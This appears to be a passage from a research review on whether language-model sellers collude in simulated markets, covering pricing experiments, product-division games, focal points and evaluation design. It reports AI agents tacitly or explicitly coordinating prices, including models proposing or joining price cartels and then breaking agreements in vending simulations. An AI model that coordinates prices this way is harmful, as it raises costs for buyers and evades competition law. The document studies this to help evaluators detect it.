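Lee had expected mixed markets to be less collusive, because sellers should find it harder to predict a rival that follows different rules. The average index was 0.31 in the mixed markets and 0.40 in the single-model markets, but the difference was not statistically significant. Lee therefore concludes that mixing models does not by itself reduce collusion.

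In all seven mixed markets, however, the average price was below the average from the same models' own markets, although the difference was only 0.02 for Gemini and Claude. Adding Claude to a Gemini market raised profits mainly by preventing the overpriced runs, so the sellers gained without charging more on average. With Gemini and DeepSeek, the index rose by 0.25 even though the average price was slightly lower. Much of the price difference in the other markets comes from GPT, whose own markets were so overpriced that almost any partner would have lowered the price. Mixing these models therefore seems to have helped buyers, even where it also raised profits.

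The market with all four models had a lower average price than any of the single-model markets. Ten of its 20 runs ended near Nash, seven were partly collusive and three were near the joint maximum. The market had not settled by the end, since its index was 0.15 over the last 100 rounds but 0.02 over the last 50, so it must have been about 0.28 in the 50 rounds before that.

GPT's presence may explain this result better than the number of different models. The three pairs without GPT had an average index of 0.66, compared with 0.58 for those models' own markets. The three pairs with GPT averaged 0.07, compared with an expected 0.22. Prices settled in 50 of the 60 paired runs without GPT, but in only 6 of the 60 with it. One unstable seller may have been enough to disrupt the four-model market. A market with only Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek would help separate the two explanations, but Lee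 did not run one.

The evidence for each separate combination is weak. With seven comparisons, one or two might look significant by chance, and after correction for this, none of the differences in the index remained significant on Lee's main test. The drop in the four-model market remained significant on a secondary test, but only just (p = 0.049).

Lee relies instead on the overall pattern, in which all three pairs with Gemini had a higher index than expected and all three pairs without it had a lower one. A split like this could easily have arisen by chance. If three of the six pairs were above expectation at random, there would be a 40 percent chance that those three were either all the pairs with any one of the four models or all the pairs without it.

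Lee collected the runs in two batches of ten on consecutive days. For Gemini and GPT, the average index was 0.05 on the first day and 0.65 on the second. In DeepSeek's own markets, it rose from 0.04 to 0.43. Lee can't rule out that a company changed its model overnight, but such swings could also occur by chance in samples of ten. An evaluator who had stopped after the first day would have reported that Gemini and GPT hardly colluded.

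### Who leads and who earns more

All 220 Gemini sellers in the experiment opened at 3.00, and all 220 Claude sellers opened at 2.50. DeepSeek sellers opened at 2.74 on average and GPT sellers at 1.87, but their opening prices varied widely. Prices then usually fell for about 30 rounds before most Gemini and Claude sellers almost stopped changing theirs. Lee argues that prices ended higher in markets with Gemini because they started higher and stopped falling early.

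The opening price can't be the whole explanation. DeepSeek sellers opened higher than Claude sellers on average, but prices in all-DeepSeek markets ended 0.40 lower than in all-Claude markets. DeepSeek sellers changed their prices in 77 percent of the first 30 rounds, compared with 27 percent for Claude sellers, and more often responded to being undercut by lowering their own price. Making Gemini sellers open at 2.00 would show how much their first price matters.

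In mixed markets, the sellers that kept the price up usually earned less than their partners. When Gemini met DeepSeek, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers charged 1.79. That small difference gave the DeepSeek sellers an index of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for Gemini. Lee connects this with an older theory of price leadership, in which one firm sets a high price and the others charge slightly less and sell more. *How language model agents reshape price competition* found a similar pattern between Gemini sellers with different set-ups. Leaders do not always earn less than followers, though. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, the larger model led and still earned more.

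The next table shows the average index for sellers using the row's model when the other two sellers used the column's model. Where the row and column are the same model, the cell shows the result for the single-model market.

| Seller's model | Others use Gemini | Others use Claude | Others use DeepSeek | Others use GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Claude | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
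| DeepSeek | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| GPT | 0.17 | −0.32 | −0.48 | −0.15 |

In pairs, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude earned more than Gemini, and all three earned more than GPT. With all four models in one market, Claude came first with 0.16, followed by DeepSeek with 0.12 and Gemini with 0.09. GPT was again last, with −0.29.

Gemini looks better when compared with the other models a firm could choose than when compared with its rivals. If two firms know which model the other two use, their most profitable choice is Gemini against Claude, DeepSeek or GPT, and Claude against Gemini. For example, two firms facing DeepSeek would do better with Gemini (0.59) than with DeepSeek (0.24), even though their rivals would earn more than they did. These are averages from 20 runs, and the comparison assumes that two firms switch together. Still, it suggests that firms would not necessarily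 move away from models that lead just because followers earn more.

### Expected punishment or prices that stopped moving

High profits alone don't show that these sellers avoided undercutting rivals because they expected retaliation. Lee measured how often sellers cut their own price in the round after a rival newly undercut them by at least a cent. In rounds 2 to 30, Gemini sellers did so 51 percent of the time and Claude sellers 54 percent. After round 30, these rates fell to 22 and 18 percent. A third of the Gemini sellers and two-fifths of the Claude sellers never changed their price again.

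Such weak responses would not deter a seller that understood them. But most of the late undercuts may have been too small to justify a response. If all four sellers charge 2.00, each earns 0.200. If one then drops its price to 1.99, its profit rises to 0.204 and its rivals' profits fall to 0.198. The sellers saw profits rounded to two decimal places, so all three figures would have appeared as 0.20. If one seller dropped its price to 1.60, it would earn 0.33 and its rivals would earn 0.11. The rivals would notice that and might respond differently.

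The figures for matching also suggest that many undercuts were small or brief. When a rival undercut a Gemini seller after round 30, the two prices were within two cents of each other by the next round 48 percent of the time, but the Gemini seller had cut its own price only 22 percent of the time. When the prices were that close without a cut by the Gemini seller, either the gap had already been two cents or less, or the rival had raised its price again.

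The sellers' limited memory may have helped keep prices fixed. Once prices had been constant for 20 rounds, the history table did not show what happened after a price cut. A seller could retain lessons from the early rounds only in its plan and insight, which it rewrote every round. It might then leave its price alone because it still expected retaliation, or because it saw no evidence that another price would be better.

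The sellers' notes do not settle the question. Gemini and Claude sellers mentioned cooperation or coordination in about half of their notes. "Price war" appeared in 26 percent of Gemini's notes but only 4 percent of Claude's, although Claude's own markets were at least as collusive. Lee warns that a model's stated reasons may not be the real causes of its choices. The Gemini sellers that stopped at 3.00 described their situation as a stable cooperative equilibrium in which nobody had an incentive to deviate. But a seller could have earned about sixteen times as much for one round by dropping its price to 1.80. Even if its rivals had then punished it with Nash play forever, it would have earned more than twice as much per round as before.

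In the runs that stopped at 3.00, the models therefore failed to find a profitable price. The runs near 2.00 are harder to classify, because coordinated prices would look the same as prices that had just stopped moving. The experiment shows that models from different companies can reach and hold very profitable prices together. It does not show that they hold those prices because they expect to be punished for deviating, since Lee did not run Calvano and colleagues' forced-deviation test.

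Lee tested four cheap models that did little or no reasoning. Stronger models might respond better to profitable chances to undercut rivals or to the risk of retaliation. Every market had four sellers, so the experiment cannot show whether separately trained models become less collusive as the number of sellers grows.

### Models that divide up products

In a different kind of test, sellers can coordinate by dividing up products. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) put two copies of a model in a market with two products, A and B. One seller could make A for 40 and B for 50, and the other had the opposite costs. Each product's price was 100 minus half its total output.

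At the Nash equilibrium, each seller makes about 47 units of the product that costs it less to make and 27 of the other. Both products then sell for 63.33, and each seller earns 1,444. If each instead makes 60 units of its lower-cost product and none of the other, both prices rise to 70 and each seller earns 1,800. A seller could earn another 200 in one round by also making 20 units of the other product, so threatening to return to the Nash quantities can sustain this division of the market if the discount factor is at least 0.36.

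Human sellers with unequal costs often struggled to coordinate because they had no obvious way to share one market. Here, each seller makes one product more cheaply, which suggests how to divide the market. The prompt also included a hint that producing very little or none of a product might be justified if costs were high.

Lin and colleagues found that many of the six models they tested divided the products, but only a few restricted output enough to harm buyers. In one GPT-4.1 run, the sellers divided the products completely, and consumer surplus, the benefit buyers get above what they pay, was 27 percent lower than at the Nash equilibrium. Full collusion would have lowered it by 33 percent. GPT-4.1 sellers also divided the products when the costs were 49 and 50. That run is better evidence of coordination, because such a small cost difference gives each seller almost no reason to specialise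 independently.

In *Institutional AI* (2026), Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues used this game to compare pairs of models from the same company with pairs from different companies. They scored each run from 0 (no evidence of market division) to 4 (severe). The table shows each pair's average score over 15 runs with no rules against collusion.

| Sellers | Average score |
|---|---|
| Two Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 |
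| Two GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 |
| Two Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 |
| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 |

Pairs of models from different companies had an average score of 3.22, and pairs of copies of the same model averaged 2.98, a difference that could be due to chance. Half of all runs received the highest score. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that using models from different companies does not reliably disrupt collusion. Their conclusion is consistent with Lee's overall comparison of profits.

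However, their score measures only how far sellers specialise and how concentrated each product's output is, not prices. With costs of 40 and 50, a run counts as severe if one seller puts more than about 84 percent of its output into one product, which can happen without harming buyers. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note that sellers in the original version of Lin and colleagues' study often made about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. If both sellers did this, each favouring its lower-cost product, both prices would be 57.50, below the Nash level, and each seller would earn slightly less than its Nash profit. The study is therefore good evidence that models from different companies specialise as readily as copies of one model do, but weak evidence that they keep prices high.

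### Stronger models that can send messages

In tests with more capable models, the sellers have been able to communicate. The AI testing company Andon Labs has models run competing vending machines for a simulated year. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a game in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 could email each other under pseudonyms. The models began to coordinate prices after learning that their machines would compete on the same street. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price but soon sold below it.

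Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that these three newer models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, did not collude in any of their four games together. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time, whereas Opus 5 had proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its games. A new version of a model can therefore behave very differently from the one before it.

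These games test whether models will make an explicit agreement. A model that refuses to join a cartel might still match its rivals' high prices without communicating, and a model that proposes one might be unable to coordinate without sending messages. Andon Labs does not compare the prices with a Nash benchmark, so the lack of cartels in the newer games does not show that the models priced competitively.

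## Can shared training replace talk?

Written chat raised human sellers' prices most where they had failed to coordinate without it. Chat may be less necessary for language models, because their makers train them by similar methods on overlapping text. Two models that have never had contact may therefore still tend to choose the same price or predict the same reaction to a price cut.

### Matching without a message

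In 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling considered how two people who cannot communicate might win a prize by naming the same positive number. Because people's favourite numbers differ, he thought they would do better to look for one that is clearly unique, such as 1, the smallest. *The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994) found, as he expected, that people who needed to match a partner often chose 1, while those who only had to write down a number gave scattered answers.

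Numbers are still hard to match. In *Coordination when there are restricted and unrestricted options*, Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden (2017) asked 100 students to give the same answer as a random partner in 16 categories. The students could give any answer in half of the categories and chose from a list of five in the other half. The table shows how often two randomly chosen participants would give the same answer.

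| Category | Any answer | List of five |
|---|---|---|
| Sports | 85% | 65% |
| Fast food chains | 71% | 61% |
| Flowers | 53% | 35% |
| Metals | 24% | 57% |
| Positive numbers | 18% | 27% |

Numbers had the lowest match rate of all 16 categories when participants could answer freely. When participants chose from a list of five numbers, they matched only slightly more often than the 20 percent expected by chance, and the most common answer was 10, although 1 was on the list. Prices are numbers too, but sellers in a market usually have other clues, such as a price ceiling.

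Two models can also match without trying to, because they have the same habits. Suppose a model chooses among three round prices, 100, 90 and 80, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Two copies that choose independently match with probability

0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54.

If the second model instead has probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the match rate is

0.7 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.29,

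which is lower than the 33 percent they would get by choosing at random. Strong habits therefore help only if the other model shares them. More sellers also make a match less likely, even among copies. Four copies of the first model would all choose the same price only 24 percent of the time.

Trying to match makes these differences larger. If each model always chose the price it normally favours, two copies would match every time and the two different models never would.

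Sellers lose little by failing to match prices in the first round if the market lasts many rounds. If two sellers keep drawing prices until they match and then keep that price, the copies take 1.9 rounds on average to match and the different models take 3.4. In Lee's experiment, Gemini and Claude sellers never opened at the same price, yet they were the most collusive pairing.

### Why a shared price is not enough

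Schelling's players want only to match, but sellers have a reason not to. Suppose two sellers have zero costs, and a single buyer purchases from the cheaper one, choosing at random if their prices are equal. The table shows how a seller would do against the first model above.

| Seller's price | Chance of matching | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70% | 35 |
| 90 | 20% | 72 |
| 80 | 10% | 76 |

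The price that both sellers are most likely to choose is the least profitable one. If similar training helps a seller predict its rival's price, it also helps the seller exploit that rival. For example, if the rival charged 100 every time, the seller could earn 90 by undercutting it but only 50 by matching it.

A price of 100 can last in a repeated market if each seller expects retaliation for undercutting it. The Nash price here is 80, at which each earns 40, so the threat of returning to it forever is enough if the discount factor is at least (90 − 50)/(90 − 40) = 0.8. Shared training could help here too, by giving both sellers the same rule for how to punish a price cut and when to stop. The two Q-learning programs with different punishment prices, described earlier, got stuck because they lacked a shared rule. But the models would then need to react to a rival in the same way, as well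 as favour the same price.

Some evidence suggests that models differ in those reactions. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested models against 13 fixed strategies for cooperation games, including tit-for-tat and grim trigger. It found that models from different companies and generations became more alike in competitive play but not in cooperation.

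Focal points also lose much of their power when players disagree about which outcome is best. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, found that people often chose the same obvious label when both earned the same from it, but often failed to coordinate when their payoffs differed even slightly. This agrees with the experiments in which human sellers with slightly different costs stopped coordinating. Giving two firms' models similar training would not remove the firms' conflict over which outcome is best.

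### How alike models from different companies are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, the average was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent if the models had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, it was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent at random.

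Having the same maker added only about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face, after controlling for accuracy and, on Hugging Face, for other features such as the models' architecture. On Helm, accuracy mattered more than having the same maker, as an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy added about 5 points. Models from different companies may therefore become more alike as they improve.

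The comparison with random answers exaggerates the similarity, because people and models both choose some wrong answers more often than others. Kim and colleagues also found that a model sold by Google and one sold by the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions both got wrong. They know of no public link between the two, but models with different brand names may not always be separately trained.

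In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests with no correct answer, repeating each request 50 times per model. They used a program to score how similar the responses were in meaning. Average scores for pairs of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

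These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two different answers to the same request normally are. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues found that answers expressing different ideas had a median score of 0.70 to 0.72. Models with different ideas would therefore score at about the lower end of Jiang and colleagues' range. Some real similarity remains, since Jiang and colleagues' pairs of answers scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as answers with different ideas.

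Schaeffer and colleagues object that neither paper shows whether people would give more varied answers, because Jiang and colleagues did not collect answers from people. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett that compared models with people on creative tasks and found that models' answers resembled each other much more than people's did.

In the same re-analysis, Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the 750 answers, and in 85.1 percent of the 617 that used a single metaphor. Two of those 617 answers picked at random would both use the river about 72 percent of the time, well above the 54 percent for two copies in the pricing example. But answers about time were among the least varied across the 12 topics they tried, so most other choices would probably produce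 fewer matches.

### Models that try to match

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested focal points directly in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*. They gave models 28 multiple-choice questions that about 50 people had answered in earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The instructions came in three versions: choose an option, guess what someone else would choose, or coordinate with a partner. Each model answered every question 90 times, with the options in varying order. The main comparison used seven models from Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI.

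When the instructions only asked for a choice, the models matched each other more often than people did. Their advantage shrank when the players had to think about a partner. In the coordination version, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. The models seem to match mainly through shared habits, while people are better at adjusting their choices to find a match.

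Using models from one family raised the match rate, as the pricing example would predict, but more reasoning did not. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B often wrote a longer argument and then chose the first option on the list, which does not help players match when each sees the options in a different order. Asking the models for the option most culturally relevant to people brought them to the human level or above. The models consistently failed on questions that needed common sense about numbers, which suggests they may struggle to match prices.

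Aharon and colleagues also used a game in which the players' interests partly conflict. Two players each assign every disk on a board to themselves or to the other player. If they agree on a disk, the chosen player gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose 20 percent of that value. GPT-oss-120B played against choices that students had made in an earlier experiment. With plain instructions, it averaged 28.5 points and the students averaged 32.0. With instructions to be greedy, its average fell to 27.3.

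This is more like sellers dividing up customers than sellers setting prices. Once both players expect the same division, neither gains by claiming one of the other's disks, because both would then incur the penalty. By contrast, a seller that undercuts an expected price gains immediately.

### Conventions that form through contact

Groups of models can also settle on a common choice by reacting to one another. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired agents from a population of copies of one model. Each agent picked a name from a list, gained points if its partner picked the same one, and saw the results of its own recent rounds. The populations usually came to agree on a single name.

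The agents' choice of name was often predictable. In one set of tests, they had only two options, and the researchers ran 40 populations for each pair of names. In three of the pairs, all 40 populations settled on the same name (M over Q, X over Y, and Alice over Bob). With F and J, 24 of the 40 settled on F, a split that could easily be chance. Two populations that had never met would agree on M every time, but on F or J only about half the time. Contact within each group can turn a shared leaning into a firm convention, which is as close as these experiments come to shared training replacing talk between groups. Each population used only one model, so the result applies to copies of the same model.

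In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) used larger groups and no rewards. Every agent started with one of two arbitrary options. One agent at a time then saw what all the others had chosen and chose again. Öz reports in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (2026) that the agents had no memory of earlier rounds and no instruction to agree.

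Nine of the ten models followed the same formula closely. If m is the share of agents choosing option A minus the share choosing option B, an agent chooses A with probability

½ × (1 + tanh(βm)).

Here β measures how strongly the model follows the majority, and tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. Suppose 60 percent of the agents favour A, so m is 0.2. With a β of 0.5, an agent chooses A 55 percent of the time, and the majority shrinks. With a β of 2, it chooses A 69 percent of the time, and the majority grows. The threshold is a β of 1, at which the agents roughly reproduce the existing split. Complete agreement requires a higher β, about 2 for 50 agents.

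In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku did so in none. For most models, the tendency to agree weakened as groups grew. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that agreement becomes impractical above about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000 agents.

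An oligopoly with four or five sellers is far below these limits, so such models should not find it difficult to agree on a price. But the agents in both experiments saw earlier choices and could adjust to them, whereas two models that have never interacted and must match in a single round can rely only on what they already share. With enough interaction, even models trained differently could agree by following the majority. Neither experiment gave an agent anything to gain by choosing differently from the others.

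### Telling a model that it faces a copy

A seller that knows its rival is a copy might reason that both will make the same choice. In the three-price market, two sellers that are certain to choose the same price earn 50 each if they charge 100 and 40 each if they charge 80, so by this reasoning both should charge 100 even if the market opens only once. Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality. Many decision theorists reject it because choosing 100 does not cause the copy to do the same.

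Even for those who accept it, the copy has to match the seller's choice very reliably. Suppose a seller chooses between 100 and 80 and believes that its rival will make the same choice with probability r. It expects 50r from charging 100 and 40r + 80(1 − r) from charging 80. Charging 100 is better only if r is at least 8/9, or about 89 percent. Two copies that draw their prices independently do not qualify, however similar their habits, because one's draw gives no information about the other's.

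In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) tested whether models act differently when told they are playing themselves. In a 20-round public-goods game, two models each received 10 points per round and could put any number of them into a common pot. The pot grew by 60 percent and the players split it equally, so each point contributed returned only 0.8 points to the contributor but 1.6 to the pair. GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. The instructions told each model either that it faced "another AI agent" or, falsely, that it faced itself.

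The table shows how much the second message changed the average contribution when both players were told to prioritise the common good or their own payoff. In the first study, the models were reminded of the rules and their supposed opponent every round and had to explain their reasoning. The second study used new wording and left out both the reminders and the explanations.

| Model | Common good, study 1 | Own payoff, study 1 | Common good, study 2 | Own payoff, study 2 |
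|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +3.0 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +3.3 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +2.0 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | +2.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

In the first study, models pursuing their own payoff contributed much more when they thought they faced themselves, as superrational players would. But models pursuing the common good contributed less, which superrationality cannot explain. Long and Teplica suggest that these models may have been wary of an opponent as capable as themselves. In the second study, the effects were much smaller, and two of the four models with selfish instructions contributed less.

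In a third study, each model actually played against copies of itself, in groups of four. Sonnet 4 with the common-good instruction now contributed up to 2.5 points more when it knew about the copies. Qwen3 contributed up to 2.5 points more with selfish instructions, while Llama 4 contributed less. GPT-4o showed no significant change. Knowing that the other players are copies can affect a model's behaviour, but the direction depends on the model and the wording, so this knowledge is not a dependable substitute for an agreement.

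### Mistakes in common

Similar models also make the same mistakes, and these need not benefit anyone. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 firms that used language models to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. When each firm picked a model at random, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview from any of the 20. With independent random rankings, the figure would have been 0.3 percent. Part of this gap is reasonable, because accurate rankings would also put the weakest applicants at the bottom of every list. But when one model misjudges an applicant, the others will often do the same.

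The tendency to follow others can do similar harm. De Marzo told Öz that individually well-aligned agents can reach "collectively misaligned states" just by conforming. Lee's GPT sellers are a commercial example, since they followed one another to prices so high that both sellers and buyers were worse off.

If similarity could replace talk, copies of the same model should coordinate clearly better than models from different companies. Neither Lee nor Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found clear evidence of that. This may be because all the models are already similar enough, or because seeing each other's prices matters more than shared training once a market is under way. Differences between models can even help sellers, as when Claude kept Gemini sellers from charging too much.

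## What the cases predict and which conditions evaluators should vary

Findings about human sellers carry over to AI sellers only in part, and several of them have no AI test yet.

| Condition | Human prediction | AI result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sellers | Pairs often coordinate, groups of four rarely do | Q-learning programs coordinate somewhat less in larger groups; three DeepSeek copies did as well as two, but four and five did worse | Mixed |
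| Number of separately trained sellers | The same | No comparison across group sizes | Untested |
| Symmetry of costs | Unequal costs usually prevent coordination on quantities | Unequal costs weaken Q-learning programs' coordination slightly; language models have divided products by cost | Mixed |
| Feedback on rivals' prices | Little effect, perhaps slightly less competition | Usually higher prices, but the effect depends on the rival | Mixed |
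| Feedback on rivals' profits | More competition | No language-model comparison | Untested |
| Horizon: value of later rounds | Collusion collapses as a known end approaches | Patient DeepSeek pairs charge more than myopic ones | Carried over |
| Horizon: course of a long market | Pairs compete at first and slowly learn to coordinate | Lee's models mostly opened above the joint-profit price and came down | Reversed |
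| Prior contact with other partners | Experience helps people coordinate sooner with new partners | Q-learning programs lose most of their coordination with a new partner | Reversed |
| Prior conversation | Prices stay high after talking stops | No comparison | Untested |

### Four people and four models

The cases conflict most for markets with four sellers. Four human sellers rarely stay above the Nash benchmark, but four Claude or four Gemini sellers in Lee's experiment captured more than 70 percent of the available gain.

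The switch from quantities to prices can't be the whole explanation. Huck and colleagues' groups of four price-setters also sold differentiated goods, and they raised the price at most 5 percent of the way from the Nash level to the joint-profit level. Incentives don't explain much either. The Friedman index is about 0.78 in Lee's market, and three human Cournot sellers who faced a similar index of 0.75 hardly coordinated.

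A better candidate is what the sellers knew. Huck and colleagues' price-setters knew the demand and had a calculator for finding the most profitable reply, so they could see what undercutting would earn. Lee's models had neither the demand information nor a calculator, and some may have kept their prices high because they never learned what undercutting would earn. They also saw each rival's price but not its profit, so they couldn't identify the top earner and copy it.

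The range of permitted prices may matter too. Lee's sellers could charge anything from 0 to 5, and the Nash price was 1.33. Sellers that picked prices at random would charge 2.50 on average, well above the joint-profit price of 2.05. Careless choices can therefore look like collusion in Lee's market, though they can look like competition in a Cournot market.

The number of rounds probably matters less. Claude sellers settled within 15 rounds, while no group of four people in Oechssler and colleagues' experiment formed a lasting cartel in 1,200 rounds. But people usually knew which round was the last, and Lee's models did not.

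Finally, the number of distinct models may matter more than the number of sellers, because copies of the same model do not make independent decisions. Every Claude seller opened at the same price, which four unrelated sellers would be unlikely to do. In the only market where all four models differed, the average collusion index was 0.02, close to a human result, although the unstable GPT seller, rather than the mix of models, could explain the low index.

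Two experiments would narrow this down. One would have four people play 200 rounds, as Lee's models did, with exactly the same information. The other would compare four-seller markets containing one, two, three and four distinct models, using only models that settle on a price when they play against copies of themselves.

### Conditions to vary

**Number of sellers.** Evaluators should test markets with two, three, four and five sellers under two payoff designs. The first is the ordinary version of Calvano and colleagues' market, in which each added seller lowers the Nash price, raises the joint-profit price and increases the incentive to undercut. The second should keep all three the same for every number of sellers, as Hanaki and Masiliūnas did in markets where sellers choose quantities.

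This takes a small change to the demand formula. Write A for how attractive a seller's offer is, with A = e^((a − p)/μ), where p is its price, a is the quality of its product and μ measures how much the products differ. Write A₀ for the attraction of buying nothing. Seller i's sales are then

- ordinary payoffs: Aᵢ / (Aᵢ + the sum of its rivals' A + A₀)
- incentive-constant payoffs: Aᵢ / (Aᵢ + the average of its rivals' A + A₀)

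The formulas are identical when there are two sellers. Under the second formula, a seller in a larger group whose rivals all charge the same price faces the same choice as a duopolist, so the Nash price stays at 1.47, the best common price at 1.92, and the lowest discount factor that sustains that common price at about 0.39. If coordination weakens with group size only under ordinary payoffs, incentives are the likely cause. If it weakens under both, doubt about the other sellers or harder learning is more likely. The one remaining difference is that a price cut hurts each rival less in a larger group and so is harder to notice.

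Evaluators should recalculate the benchmarks for every condition. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a position paper with its own pricing experiments, describes a three-seller market with values of a and μ adjusted to keep both benchmark prices close to their two-seller levels. The reported values keep the Nash price at 1.47 but, if nothing else changed, raise the joint-profit price from 1.92 to about 2.85.

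Four levels of **model origin** would cover most of the question: copies of one model, different models from one family, models from different developers, and models from different developers that have practised together. Comparing the last two isolates the effect of prior contact. The models could practise by playing a few hundred rounds in an earlier market and keeping their notes, or by training further in the same market.

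Evaluators should draw the models for each run at random from a larger set and test each model against copies of itself, because a single unstable model can determine the result. They should also keep the amount of reasoning similar. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that differences between multi-agent systems may come from the prompts or the extra computation rather than the interaction.

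Keppo and colleagues note that Fish and colleagues found high prices even when one GPT-4 seller had a better product. Nobody has tested unequal costs as thoroughly for language models that sell one product each. Evaluators could give one seller a cost of 1 and the other a cost of 0.50, then compare the results with those from Calvano and colleagues' programs.

Evaluators can vary patience by stating a time horizon in the prompt, but they should first check that the model can act on it. Keppo and colleagues gave their DeepSeek-R1 model the demand formula and asked for a one-round price. Its answer was within 5 percent of the best price in 46 of 50 trials for one competing seller, 42 of 50 for the other, and 48 of 50 for a monopolist. Without the formula, a single seller needed 224 rounds to settle within 1 percent of the best price. A market that runs for only 200 rounds may therefore end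 before a model could find the best price, even without a rival.

Evaluators could vary the feedback sellers get about their rivals, showing them nothing, only rivals' prices, only rivals' profits, or both. If models copy the top earner as people do, showing profits should lower prices. Evaluators should keep the format of the history fixed in this comparison and vary it separately. *How language model agents reshape price competition* recommends that certification tests also vary how often a model updates its price, how much it remembers and whether it returns one price or a distribution.

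**Run length.** In Lee's 300-round pilots with copies of each model, rounds 151 to 200 gave essentially the same results as rounds 251 to 300. Lee did not stop runs early once prices had settled, because some markets changed late and the models differed in how often this happened. Keppo and colleagues did stop early, so their runs could have missed such changes.

A late change can reverse a result. In the winner-takes-all market, a Gemini seller with raw histories held a high price against a learning rule called coin betting, which charged one or two steps less. The Gemini seller stopped charging the high price after about 200 rounds, too late for a 150-round test to record, and both prices fell to about 0.19, roughly a third of the way from cost to the ceiling.

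**Price scale.** Evaluators can move a joint-profit price of 2.00 away from a round number by multiplying all costs and prices by 3.2, which makes it 6.40. Multiplying by 10 gives 20.00, which is still round. They can also add the same non-round amount, such as 0.37, to the cost, the product quality and every price, which leaves profits unchanged. Changing the numbers also makes this widely used market harder to recognize, which is useful because models may have read about it. The certification paper recommends keeping test markets off the public internet and replacing them often.

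**What the sellers are told.** Evaluators could leave the rivals out of the prompt, call them AI agents, or identify them as copies of the same model or as another company's model. They should also vary whether that description is true and word the goal in several ways, including one that warns against collusion. The table shows how much wording mattered in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, which paired copies of a small DeepSeek-R1 model. Each row averages 20 runs of 300 rounds. Both indices are 0 at the Nash equilibrium and 1 at the joint-profit maximum.

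| Instruction | Price | Price index | Profit index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | 1.67 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| The same, and someone will monitor your behaviour | 1.62 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| The same, and collude | 1.78 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| The same, but avoid collusion | 1.90 | 0.94 | 0.19 |
| The same, but avoid collusion, with a definition of a cartel | 2.07 | 1.32 | 0.01 |

When the prompt warned sellers against collusion, they earned less than when it told them to collude, but buyers paid more. An evaluator who measured only profit would therefore think the warning had worked. Keppo and colleagues' GPT-5-mini sellers had reacted to a similar warning by cutting prices almost to cost. The certification paper reports that GPT-5.4 followed such instructions better than the small model did, so one model's response to a warning is weak evidence of how another will respond.

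### Telling coordination from high prices

Evaluators should report the price index and the profit index together, and sort runs into outcome categories like Lee's before averaging results. In the all-Gemini markets, a few overpriced runs pulled the mean profit index down to 0.72, while the median was 0.87.

Evaluators should measure harm to buyers separately from sellers' profit. Lee scaled consumer surplus so that it was 1 at the Nash price and 0 at the price that maximizes joint profit. The all-Gemini markets scored −0.19, so buyers were worse off than under a monopoly even though the sellers had not reached monopoly profit. The market with all four models scored 0.94.

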